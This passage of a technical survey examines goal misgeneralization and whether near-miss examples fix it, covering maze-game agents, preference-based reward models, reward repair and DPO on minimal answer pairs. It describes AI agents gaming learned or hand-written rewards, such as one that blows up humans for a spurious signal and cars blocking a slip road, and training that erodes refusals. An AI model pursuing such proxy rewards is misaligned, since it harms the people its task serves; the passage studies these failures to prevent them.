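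Suppose that an agent's total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and that 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses nothing in the other 99%. In the distinguishing levels, it can lose at most 1 each time. Its average loss is therefore at most

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

Training rarely finds the best possible policy. Suppose it can stop at any policy whose average return is within 0.01 of the best. If at most 1% of training levels are distinguishing, it can then stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. By Theorem 1, such a policy is acceptable whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerated loss. If 90% of levels after training are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy goal loses more than 0.8 in each, the same agent loses more than 0.72 on average.

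The lemma by Friedl and colleagues requires the two objectives to have exactly the same best policies in training. Theorem 1 shows that near agreement is enough if training is only approximate. Like the lemma, it shows that misgeneralization is possible but not how likely it is.

The calculation depends only on how common distinguishing levels are and how much the agent loses in them. How closely those levels resemble ordinary ones matters only if it changes that loss.

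### The share needed in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games with a mouse as the agent. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. The last column shows roughly what share ordinary training needed to prevent misgeneralization.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
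|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese placed at random | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, the agents still did well in ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy goal in distinguishing ones, so they hadn't simply failed to learn the game.

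Training for 200 million steps took about 6,100 rounds of 256 newly generated levels each, or 1.56 million levels in total. When 1% of the levels were distinguishing, an agent trained on Cheese in the Corner saw about 15,600 of them, all with correct rewards, and still misgeneralized. The learner that kept a list of 16 goals needed only two well-chosen examples to identify the right one.

The number needed also depends on how the network's input represents the objects in the maze. In Cheese on a Dish, the input is a stack of grids. One grid marks the cheese and six identical grids mark the dish, which makes the dish easier to learn from. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish on only one grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Adding more copies made misgeneralization much more likely. The mazes and the reward rule stayed the same, so a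 trainer can't work out the number needed from the examples alone.

A network's inductive bias can also determine which of two goals an agent learns when training contains no cases that distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, with nothing to indicate whether colour or shape mattered. When they then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

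### Does the share matter, or the number?

An agent trained for longer sees more distinguishing levels, even if their share of the training levels stays the same. When that share was 0.1% in Cheese on a Dish, agents given ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, ordinary training did not match most of the regret-based methods described below, even after 1.5 billion steps.

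The number of distinguishing levels the agent met, rather than their share, could explain much of this difference. At a share of 0.1%, the agent had met about 1,600 distinguishing levels after 200 million steps. At 0.01%, an agent trained for 1.5 billion steps would have met only about 1,200.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They analyse an idealized learner that trades performance against simplicity. Let δG be how much more reward the intended policy earns per episode on average than the proxy policy, and let δλ be how much more complex the intended policy is. The learner prefers the simpler proxy policy until it has seen about n* episodes, where

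n* / log n* = δλ / δG.

Suppose the difference in complexity is 200 and the proxy policy loses 1 in each distinguishing episode. If 10% of episodes are distinguishing, δG is 0.1 and the learner switches after about 19,800 episodes. If 1% are distinguishing, δG is 0.01 and it switches after about 248,000. The share of distinguishing episodes falls tenfold, but the number of them before the switch rises only from about 2,000 to 2,500.

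Whether ordinary network training follows this rule is an open question, but Elliott and colleagues found similar stages in a simplified Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. They placed the cheese at random in 40% to 70% of episodes. The agents first moved up and left regardless of where the cheese was. Many then headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it lay along the way. They later learned to go straight to the cheese. Stopping training too early could therefore leave an agent with a proxy goal even when distinguishing cases were common.

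How much an agent loses in each distinguishing case also matters. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models that could search the web or run code. They added an irrelevant tag to the factual questions, which usually called for a search. On school maths problems, one such tag raised the rate of pointless searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because a model can ignore its search results and still answer correctly.

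In training, every factual question carried the tag and no maths question did, so there were no distinguishing cases to discourage this habit. Adding some might have had little effect, because the reward depended only on the final answer. When Yang and colleagues penalized each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, the pointless searches almost disappeared.

### Looking for the levels where the agent loses most

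If rare mistakes have too little effect on the average, a trainer can look for the levels where they happen and repeat those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this using regret, which is the best possible average reward in a level minus the average reward the agent gets there. If the best policy earns 0.95 and an agent that runs to the corner earns nothing, the agent's regret is 0.95, however rarely the level occurs.

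Ordinary training tries to maximize the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training instead tries to make the largest regret in any level as small as possible:

minimize over policies π: max over levels θ of [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)].

Here V(π, θ) is the average reward that policy π earns in level θ, and V*(θ) is the most that any policy can earn there.

If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can be best in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within 0.01 of this minimum has regret of at most 0.01 in every level, and therefore at most 0.01 on average over any mix of levels it later encounters (Theorem 2). By contrast, an average regret of 0.01 in ordinary training allows total failure in 1% of levels.

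The guarantee covers only levels that training could have included, and it assumes correct rewards in them. It wouldn't rule out the approval goal from the vault example, because a fooled labeller would reward the wrong behaviour in the levels that matter. It also weakens when the agent can't see everything it needs to know. For example, the rewarded order in the sphere task is hidden, so no policy can be best in every episode from the start.

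Choosing the levels with the lowest reward worked badly when Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in Cheese in the Corner. The search mostly found mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Such mazes made up about 80% of the stored levels for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of newly generated ordinary levels. The agents did poorly even in ordinary levels. A search for high regret rejects impossible mazes, because no policy could do better in them and their regret is therefore zero.

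### How well the search worked

Existing methods only approximate minimax regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two. Both store 4,096 levels and repeatedly train the agent on those where its estimated regret is highest. Prioritized level replay fills the store with newly generated levels. ACCEL also edits copies of stored levels and keeps the copies with high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting point, but they couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

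In Cheese in the Corner, both methods prevented misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed. ACCEL did best when it could calculate the highest possible reward exactly. It was then robust in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

A trainer usually can't calculate the best possible reward, so the methods also used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level as an estimate. This caused ACCEL to fail in Keys and Chests, where it did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to do well there by luck. Suppose it could open three chests but has never opened more than one. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, and the search moves on to other levels even though the agent could do much better.

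Good average results could also hide failures. To look for them, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in a maze with fixed walls and a fixed starting point, placing the cheese in each of 122 positions. This resembles a contrast set for a text classifier, because only one feature changes. The better methods generally handled more positions, but some agents still failed to get the cheese in certain positions.

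### Edits that create the missing cases

When training contains no distinguishing levels, a method that only selects existing levels can't help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried different kinds of edits with ACCEL, making 12 small changes to produce each edited level. The table describes the edits for Cheese in the Corner.

| Changes to a stored level | Effect on distinguishing levels | Result |
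|---|---|---|
| 12 changes to walls or starting point | copies existing ones but creates none | strong if training contains some |
| 11 such changes, then the cheese goes to the corner or a random place in the original proportions | creates them only as often as the original mix | weaker |
| A random mixture of both kinds of change | copies some and creates some | in between |
| 11 changes to walls or starting point, then the cheese goes to a random place | creates them freely | works even if training contains none |

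The last kind of edit prevented misgeneralization even when the level generator never produced a distinguishing level. It filled the store with distinguishing levels whether ACCEL calculated or estimated the highest possible reward. The designer had to allow edits that moved the cheese, but didn't have to know that the agent was heading for the corner. The search kept the moved-cheese levels because the agent did badly in them.

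This is the closest existing test of near misses in agents, but the edited levels are not near misses in Winston's sense. A level and its copy can differ in a dozen ways, and the final change may move the cheese all the way across the maze. The agent also doesn't receive the two versions as a pair.

The experiment also doesn't show that similarity to an existing level helps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expected the freest edits to perform about as well as training with only distinguishing levels, because both provide many distinguishing levels. Mazes built from scratch might have worked equally well. Testing this would require comparing edited levels with unrelated ones while keeping the number of distinguishing levels the same.

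The first two rows suggest that varying a useful case helps. The copies in the first row change other parts of the maze but keep the cheese where it exposed the agent's mistake. In the second row's copies, the cheese is usually back in the corner when distinguishing levels are rare. Keeping the cheese in place worked better, but it also gave the agent more distinguishing levels.

### How far should the cheese move?

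In another maze game, Langosco and colleagues varied how far the cheese could be from the top-right corner. They placed it at random within a region in that corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. The agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

This seems surprising after CoinRun. If we ignore walls, the cheese is outside the corner square in three quarters of levels with a two-by-two region, and in 24 out of 25 with a five-by-five region. Both shares are far above the 2% that greatly improved the CoinRun agents.

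A likely explanation is that these levels rule out "go to the corner square" but not "go to the corner area and look for cheese there". Cheese just outside that area would expose the second goal, but no training level includes it. As in the coin game, removing the unnecessary corner requirement takes a success far from the corner, here a reward for reaching cheese at the other end of the maze.

An agent's behaviour can also reflect more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent trained with cheese near the corner and found signs that it pursued both the cheese and the corner. When the routes to the two diverged, its choice was related to distances in the maze, including the distance between the cheese and the corner. A test with the cheese nearby could therefore be misleading about what the agent would do when the cheese is far away.

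Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Cheese in the Corner. They restricted the cheese in distinguishing levels to a square region around the corner, varied the region's size, and then tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with the regret-based methods sometimes learned to find it anywhere, so nearby distinguishing cases can be enough when training repeats them often.

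Ordinary training did poorly with every region, even the largest, which covered the whole maze. Distinguishing levels were evidently too rare for it to succeed at any distance, so its failure doesn't show whether nearby cases are more or less useful than distant ones.

In both experiments, a larger region also made the cheese's position more varied. It probably increased the reward lost by going to the corner instead of the cheese, too. An agent that reaches the corner and wanders around may soon find cheese two squares away, but it could run out of time before finding cheese on the far side of the maze. Training on nearby cases may therefore push the agent away from the proxy goal less strongly, even though these cases isolate the relevant difference more cleanly.

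The main results in these studies concern how many distinguishing cases an agent needs. None of the studies compares equal numbers of cases near to and far from ordinary ones while keeping their variety and the penalty for a mistake the same. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, come closer to Winston's one-difference examples by moving a single object while a robot's motion stays fixed, but they study learned rewards and don't compare small moves with large ones. A systematic comparison of near and far cases looks feasible in simple games, since *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents trained in successive stages, comparing more than 100 training procedures in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

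## Can near misses repair a learned reward function?

The game-playing agents received a correct reward in every level they played. Developers who have no rule for computing a correct reward train a reward model on human judgements instead, and the learned reward can then depend on a spurious feature. Training steers the agent towards whatever scores well, including situations where the spurious feature is present and the intended outcome isn't. To fix this, developers have to correct the reward model and then retrain the agent.

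### Accurate reward models, failing agents

Reward models often learn from comparisons. A person looks at two attempts at a task, A and B, and picks the better one. The model gives each attempt a total score r, and training adjusts the scores to make the person's choices as likely as possible under the formula

P(B preferred to A) = exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues tested this method on three simulated robot tasks. They generated the preferences automatically from a known true reward, so they could check what the reward model had learned. They trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true one.

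| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Agent's success, learned reward | Agent's success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each reward model was trained on 52,326 comparisons. In all three tasks, it scored the worse-performing agent higher than the agent trained on the true reward. The fault therefore lay in the learned reward, not in the agent's training.

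In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. Fast movement was slightly correlated with success in the training data, and the reward model had learned this correlation. Such a small error hardly affects accuracy. Suppose a model scores an attempt as minus the distance to the target, plus 0.01 times the arm's speed. If speeds in the training data range from 0 to 5, speed changes a score by at most 0.05 and rarely decides a comparison. But an arm that spins at a speed of 1,000 earns 10 points from speed alone.

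Some of the reward model's inputs, such as speed and joint angles, did not directly affect the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractor features, the agent did much better, and the improvement was almost proportional to the number removed.

The feeding task had a different problem. The reward model should have favoured reducing the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but it learned to favour moving the spoon further in one direction. Nearly all the training attempts approached the mouth from the front, where moving in that direction does bring the spoon closer. The robot then carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Removing irrelevant features couldn't fix this, because the spoon's position is relevant. The training data had to include attempts in which the spoon went too far.

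### What a single comparison can isolate

Tien and colleagues recommend wider data coverage and repeated requests for feedback. They don't test near misses, but the formula for preferences shows why these might help. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … The log-odds of preferring B to A are then

r(B) − r(A) = w₁[f₁(B) − f₁(A)] + w₂[f₂(B) − f₂(A)] + …

Any feature with the same value in both attempts has no effect on which one the person chooses. If two attempts differ only in speed, the choice depends only on the weight of speed.

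A judgement that two attempts are equally good can be just as useful. If the attempts differ only in a feature that shouldn't matter, the tie pushes that feature's weight towards zero. Like a varied positive, the tie removes requirements that failures can't remove.

A comparison can only isolate a feature that the reward model can observe. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, and the agent's success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food. Two attempts that differ only in whether the food stays on the spoon would be an excellent near miss for a person, but the reward model could learn nothing from them because it would receive the same input for both.

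### Choosing which attempts to compare

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) looked for comparisons that would expose a spurious feature. In three of their six grid-world tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In good attempts, the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, so calm water coincides with success. A reward model that learns to reward calm water will reward an agent for standing still anywhere.

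Their method searches a fixed collection of recorded attempts for the one whose rank would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. A person then compares that attempt with others until its place in the ranking is clear. The ranking also implies comparisons that nobody made. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A full ranking of 30 attempts yields 435 pairwise comparisons.

Chen and colleagues trained each version of the method 25 times and counted the runs that ended with a failing agent.

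| Method | Failed runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Random comparisons | 6 |
| Informative choice of comparisons, no ranking | 6 |
| Ranking, random choice of attempts | 4 |
| Ranking and informative choice | 2 |

The difference between six failures and two could easily be chance (p = 0.082), and the smaller differences are even less reliable. Still, choosing informative pairs without a ranking didn't reduce the failures at all.

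In another test, random comparisons took 1,500 questions to become as consistent as the full method, which took 300 (150 random pairs to start with and 150 more questions to build the ranking). A person would therefore answer five times as many questions with random comparisons. Chen and colleagues describe the difference as ten times the data because they count only the 150 random pairs.

In the other three tasks, a position or colour matched the goal in about 90% of training cases. The method clearly helped in one of these, raising the average return from 3.5 to 7.2. Every method did poorly on the task of finding the right door.

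The method selects attempts for what they might reveal, not for their similarity, so these comparisons aren't near misses. It also can't supply missing cases, so if no recorded attempt shows an agent stopping away from the goal, no choice of comparisons will distinguish calm water from success.

### The yellow bar and the yellow face

Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, attributes most alignment failures to poor "value generalisation", where an AI system wrongly extends its values to new situations. "Humans", a toy game from the same line of work, tests whether an agent can notice and repair such a failure in its own reward.

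Small human figures enter the screen from the left, and the player has to get them past obstacles and off the right side before they die. The player can make the leading human either drill through the obstacle in front or explode. An explosion clears nearby obstacles but also kills anyone close by. A yellow bar at the top grows whenever a human escapes. After an explosion, a large yellow frowning face appears to show the player that this was a mistake.

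The reward model learned from recordings of good play, with every rescue labelled as a reward. It identified all the rescues in unseen recordings, but it had mostly learned to detect the growing bar. When edited frames showed a human escaping while the bar stayed still, the model rarely gave a reward.

This made no difference until an agent trained on the learned reward. The designer had added the frowning face as a warning for human players. The face covers the bar with yellow, and the reward model scored it far higher than a real rescue. The face became the main source of reward for killing humans, so the agent learned to blow them up one after another.

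To find the error, the procedure compared about 400 of the highest-scoring frames from the agent's play with about 400 rewarded frames from the recordings. A simple classifier could tell the two sets apart almost immediately. It took longer to separate frames from different levels of the game, so the difference between the two sets was unusually large. The procedure then added the agent's high-scoring frames to the training data as negatives and trained a new reward model. An agent trained on the corrected reward drilled constantly, which is close to the best strategy, and saved almost everyone.

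The procedure treated unfamiliar events with high scores as bad, without a person judging the explosions. In this game they were bad, but if the agent had discovered a better way to save people, the same step would have labelled that discovery a failure. The procedure does check whether a reward leads to events that resemble the recordings, and the corrected reward did while the original didn't. However, this check favours familiar behaviour, so it would also count against a good new strategy.

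One safeguard is to keep both reward models and train the agent to do well on whichever gives the lower score. This also saved nearly everyone. Weighting the two rewards equally in an average made training unstable, and giving the original reward more weight led to disaster.

### Why the negatives left the bar in place

Another programmer reran the game's code and tested the reward models on two kinds of edited frames: "bar only" frames, where the bar grows but nobody escapes, and "frozen bar" frames, where a human escapes but the bar doesn't change. A reward model that had learned to value rescues would give low scores to the bar-only frames and high scores to the frozen-bar frames.

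Adding explosions as negatives fixed the agent's behaviour but barely changed the score for bar-only frames, which went from 0.578 to 0.597. The score for frozen-bar frames stayed near zero. The pattern was the same for every number of negatives tested, up to 720.

The programmer then added frozen-bar frames labelled as positives. As few as 40 of them raised the score for frozen-bar frames above zero and cut the score for bar-only frames from 0.516 to 0.191. Both measurements used levels the reward model hadn't trained on.

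The difference comes from which events can happen in the game.

| Human escapes | Bar grows | Can happen in play | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | original positives |
| no | no | yes | original negatives |
| no | no, but a yellow face covers it | yes | added negatives |
| yes | no | no, only in edited frames | added positives |
| no | yes | no, only in edited frames | testing only |

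The reward model might have learned "a human escapes", "the bar grows", "both happen" or "at least one happens". The original positives and negatives fit all four, and so do the explosions, because nobody escapes in them and the bar doesn't grow. The explosions do rule out "yellow appears near the bar", which was enough to stop the killing. But ordinary play can't separate rescues from bar growth, because the game's code makes them happen together.

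A frozen-bar positive, in which a human escapes but the bar doesn't grow, rules out "the bar grows" and "both happen". That leaves "a human escapes" and "at least one happens", which imply different labels for bar-only frames, where the bar grows but no human escapes. The score for these frames therefore fell because of the network's inductive bias, not because the labels required it. That bias happened to favour the intended reading once the positives had weakened the link between the bar and the reward. To rule out "at least one happens", the trainer would have to add the matching near miss, a bar-only frame labelled as a negative.

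Armstrong warns against mistaking extra data for better generalisation. If a classifier tells wolves from huskies only because its trainers added enough pictures to cover the difficult cases, those cases have become part of its training distribution. The higher score for frozen-bar frames is open to this objection because the reward model had trained on such frames from other levels, but the lower score for bar-only frames is not, because nobody had labelled any of those.

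All of this evidence comes from one toy game and an informal replication. The starting scores for bar-only frames, 0.578 and 0.516, differ by more than the change that followed the negatives, so that change is probably noise. The drop after the positives is about five times the gap between the starting scores. The experiment is worth repeating with several training runs, and with bar-only negatives for comparison.

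The wrong concept doesn't matter in the original game, because the bar never moves without a rescue. It would matter if an agent found a bug that moved the bar, or if someone used the reward model in a version of the game with a different display.

### Correcting a reward that someone wrote by hand

Comparisons can also repair a reward without replacing it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward rule that a person wrote and that agents exploit. This is specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization, but the repair faces the same question of which examples to show. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the original rule and adds a learned correction g for each step the agent takes:

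repaired reward = original reward + g.

The method trains an agent on the current reward and collects comparisons between the agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. It then updates g and repeats the cycle. If the agent has found an exploit, its behaviour is compared with behaviour that doesn't use the exploit.

Three terms determine the correction, g. The first rewards agreement with the person's preferences. The second keeps g close to zero for pairs the original rule already ranked correctly. For pairs the rule ranked wrongly, the third keeps g close to zero for the better attempt, so g mainly lowers the score of the worse one.

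Suppose the original rule gives an exploit 10 points and the reference attempt 6, but the person prefers the reference attempt. Adding 5 points to the reference attempt or subtracting 5 from the exploit would reverse the ranking. The last term adds a penalty proportional to 5² = 25 for raising the reference attempt's score and no penalty for lowering the exploit's. The method therefore lowers the exploit's score, which suits rules that score unexpected behaviour too highly.

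Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on pandemic lockdown policy, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small game about watering tomatoes. In the traffic task, the original rule rewarded a high average speed, and the agent's cars blocked a slip road so that others couldn't join the motorway. After two updates, the repaired reward produced better agents than every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch, in three of the four tasks, and it matched the best alternative in the traffic task. By the end, its agents equalled or beat those from all the alternatives in every task and did better than the reference policy.

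The choice of comparisons mattered. A similar method that learned a correction by comparing only its own agent's attempts often failed to find a good one, even with many preferences. Giving it the three-part loss closed the gap only in the traffic task. Replacing the three-part loss with a standard one made the new method less stable and less successful in all four tasks. The new method still worked with a reference policy that acted at random, so the comparison attempt doesn't have to be good.

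These results are averages over three training runs per task, and the preferences came from the true reward rather than people. Longer training on the repaired insulin reward eventually made the agent worse, which suggests some exploitable errors remained. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and error-free preferences of a particular kind, the final agent does at least as well as the reference policy, though this is a modest guarantee when the reference policy is poor.

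The pairs are also far from minimal. Two attempts at the insulin task can each contain 5,760 steps and differ at nearly all of them, so the method has to infer which steps made one attempt worse. Ngui and colleagues' edits, which move one object while a robot's motion stays fixed, would narrow down the possible causes much further.

A reward like the one in "Humans" would also be hard to repair. "The bar grows" ranks every ordinary pair of attempts correctly, so the second term would at first discourage any correction there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gradually reduce that term's influence, but this wouldn't supply the missing evidence, a rescue that leaves the bar still. Neither the agent nor the reference policy can produce one, because both have to play the game as it is.

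## Do minimally different answer pairs teach language models the intended preference?

Developers often train language models directly on comparisons, without building a separate reward model. Each training example is a preference pair: a question, two answers, and a label from a person or another model showing which answer is better. If the answers differ only in the quality the trainer cares about, the pair is a near-miss correction.

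### How a preference pair changes a model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of an answer y to a question x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

DPO uses the same formula for preferences as reward models do, but replaces the learned score with a quantity computed from the language model itself:

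r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and β is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to that copy. The score is positive if the answer has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss that training tries to reduce is

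loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

In words, the preferred answer's probability should grow by a larger factor than the rejected answer's. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the score from the best policy for a given reward r. That policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(r/β). Solving for r gives the score above plus a term that depends only on the question, which cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from the other's.

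If both answers begin with the same ten words, the probabilities of those words cancel too. Identical words after the first difference don't cancel exactly, because the model predicts each word from the ones before it. *TD-DPO* (2026) warns that ordinary DPO can therefore disturb wording that was already fine. To reduce sycophancy in conversations about autism, the paper builds pairs that differ in only a few key tokens and weights the changed and shared tokens differently.

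### Revised answers against judged answers

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early direct test of minimal pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 questions, and GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while keeping most of it intact. The revision became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one.

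They built three other datasets from the same questions and trained a copy of Llama on each. The table shows the gain on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions. Llama scored 41.45% on it before this training. APO-zero is a training objective that explicitly raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. Word overlap is the share of tokens in either answer that occur in both.

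| Preferred and rejected answers | Word overlap | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision, original | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two answers from Llama, ranked by GPT-4-turbo | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Two answers from other models, ranked by a judge | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer, Llama's answer | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

Minimal revisions gave the best result with APO-zero, but with DPO they did worse than ranked answers from Llama. These figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by its score on the same benchmark, so they overstate every method's gains. On a later version of the benchmark, the gains were much closer. Revisions gained 5.05 points with DPO and 5.95 with APO-zero, while ranked Llama answers gained 5.20 and 5.35.

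The last row helps separate the effect of minimal revision from that of a stronger writer. GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers in both the first and last rows, but only its revisions helped under these two objectives. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant differences between the unrevised answers. But word overlap can't fully explain the results, because two answers from Llama overlap almost as much as an answer and its revision.

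The revisions also change several things at once. In one example, GPT-4-turbo corrected the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three, but added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. A model could learn from this pair to count more carefully or to embellish its answers. MixEval-Hard measures general quality, so a higher score doesn't show which of these preferences the model learned.

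### What the rejected answer gets wrong

*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) gives more direct evidence about which preference a model learns. It trained the language model Qwen3-8B for a style of counselling in which the counsellor keeps the client's goal in view without arguing. The preferred answers did both, while the rejected answers gave in to the client, confronted the client, or included both kinds of failure. The table shows how often each trained version beat the original model on these two qualities, so 50% means no change.

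| Method | Keeps to the goal | Responds to the client's feelings |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, rejecting answers that give in | 52% | 53% |
| DPO, rejecting confrontation | 40% | 61% |
| DPO, rejecting both | 42% | 58% |
| Imitating the preferred answers | 35% | 52% |
| Written instruction, no training | 45% | 81% |

Training with confrontational answers as the rejected ones made the model more responsive but less persistent, even though the preferred answers were persistent. Incomplete edits did similar harm in classifiers, where correcting one relevant feature weakened another. Rejecting answers that gave in had no clear effect on either quality. A written instruction improved responsiveness more than any of the training methods did.

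### Combining near misses with ties

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method for training reward models that combines near misses with ties. A language model first identifies qualities that should matter, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them, while trying to leave everything else unchanged.

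To create a tie, Crome takes two answers to one question and attaches them to an unrelated question. Suppose two answers about photosynthesis differ in accuracy, length and the use of bullet points. As answers to a question about the Second World War, both are useless, so neither should score higher. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal (Δ = 0), and rises to 1.13 at Δ = 2. The trainer doesn't have to know which features of style might mislead the reward model.

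Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method whose extra pairs include good answers paired with answers to different questions. They trained Gemma-2-9B on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They tested it on new comparisons from UltraFeedback and on two other benchmarks, including reWordBench, which alters text in ways such as paraphrasing it or adding odd punctuation.

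| Method | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

A developer who checked only comparisons like those in training would have missed Crome's advantage. Its training set was about as large as RRM's, so the results suggest that models learn more from answer pairs that differ in one relevant quality than from pairs that include an irrelevant answer. But the two methods differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison of near and far negatives.

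In an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, near misses alone did worse on average than near misses combined with any type of tie tested. This agrees with the coin game, in which failures could never show that a feature was unnecessary. None of the versions used ties alone, so the ablation doesn't show how much the near misses added.

Ties based on unrelated questions also fail to rule out an important proxy goal, which is to reward bullet points when the answer is relevant. Neither answer in such a tie is relevant, so a reward model with this goal would score them equally. Srivastava and colleagues tried another kind of tie that could rule it out, in which a language model improves the worse answer to match the quality of the better one while keeping the worse answer's style. This version did best on reWordBench, while ties with unrelated questions did best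 on RewardBench. The rewriting sometimes changed style along with quality.

The remaining errors still mattered when the reward model had more answers to choose from. In a safety test, another model generated several answers to each harmful request and the reward model picked one. With two answers, attacks succeeded 32.8% of the time under ordinary training and 32.2% under Crome. With 32 answers, both systems were less safe, with rates of 42.1% and 39.4%, though Crome's advantage grew.

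### When both answers become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the gap between the two answers' likelihoods, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. This can happen with pairs of similar answers.

Suppose a model can answer "No", "Never" or "Yes", and the trainer prefers "No" to "Never". To keep the example simple, suppose training can only make the model less negative overall, and "Never" is more negative than "No". Each step halves the weight of "No", quarters the weight of "Never" and doubles the weight of "Yes". Rescaling the weights so that they add up to 100% gives these probabilities, with β = 1:

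| | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.693 |
| After one step | 52% | 13% | 35% | 0.405 |
| After two steps | 26% | 3% | 70% | 0.223 |

Each step doubles the odds of "No" against "Never", so the loss keeps falling even though the model now usually answers "Yes". A real network can also raise the probability of "No" directly, but similar failures do happen. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained the small model OLMo-1B on a single question to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most.

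They call this likelihood displacement and explain it through the vectors that the network uses to represent tokens. Training pushes the network's internal state along the difference between the vectors for the preferred and rejected tokens. If the vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining difference can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

The same problem undermined safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe request and trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, and another model chose the better one. Training instead lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

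### Similar in wording or similar to the network

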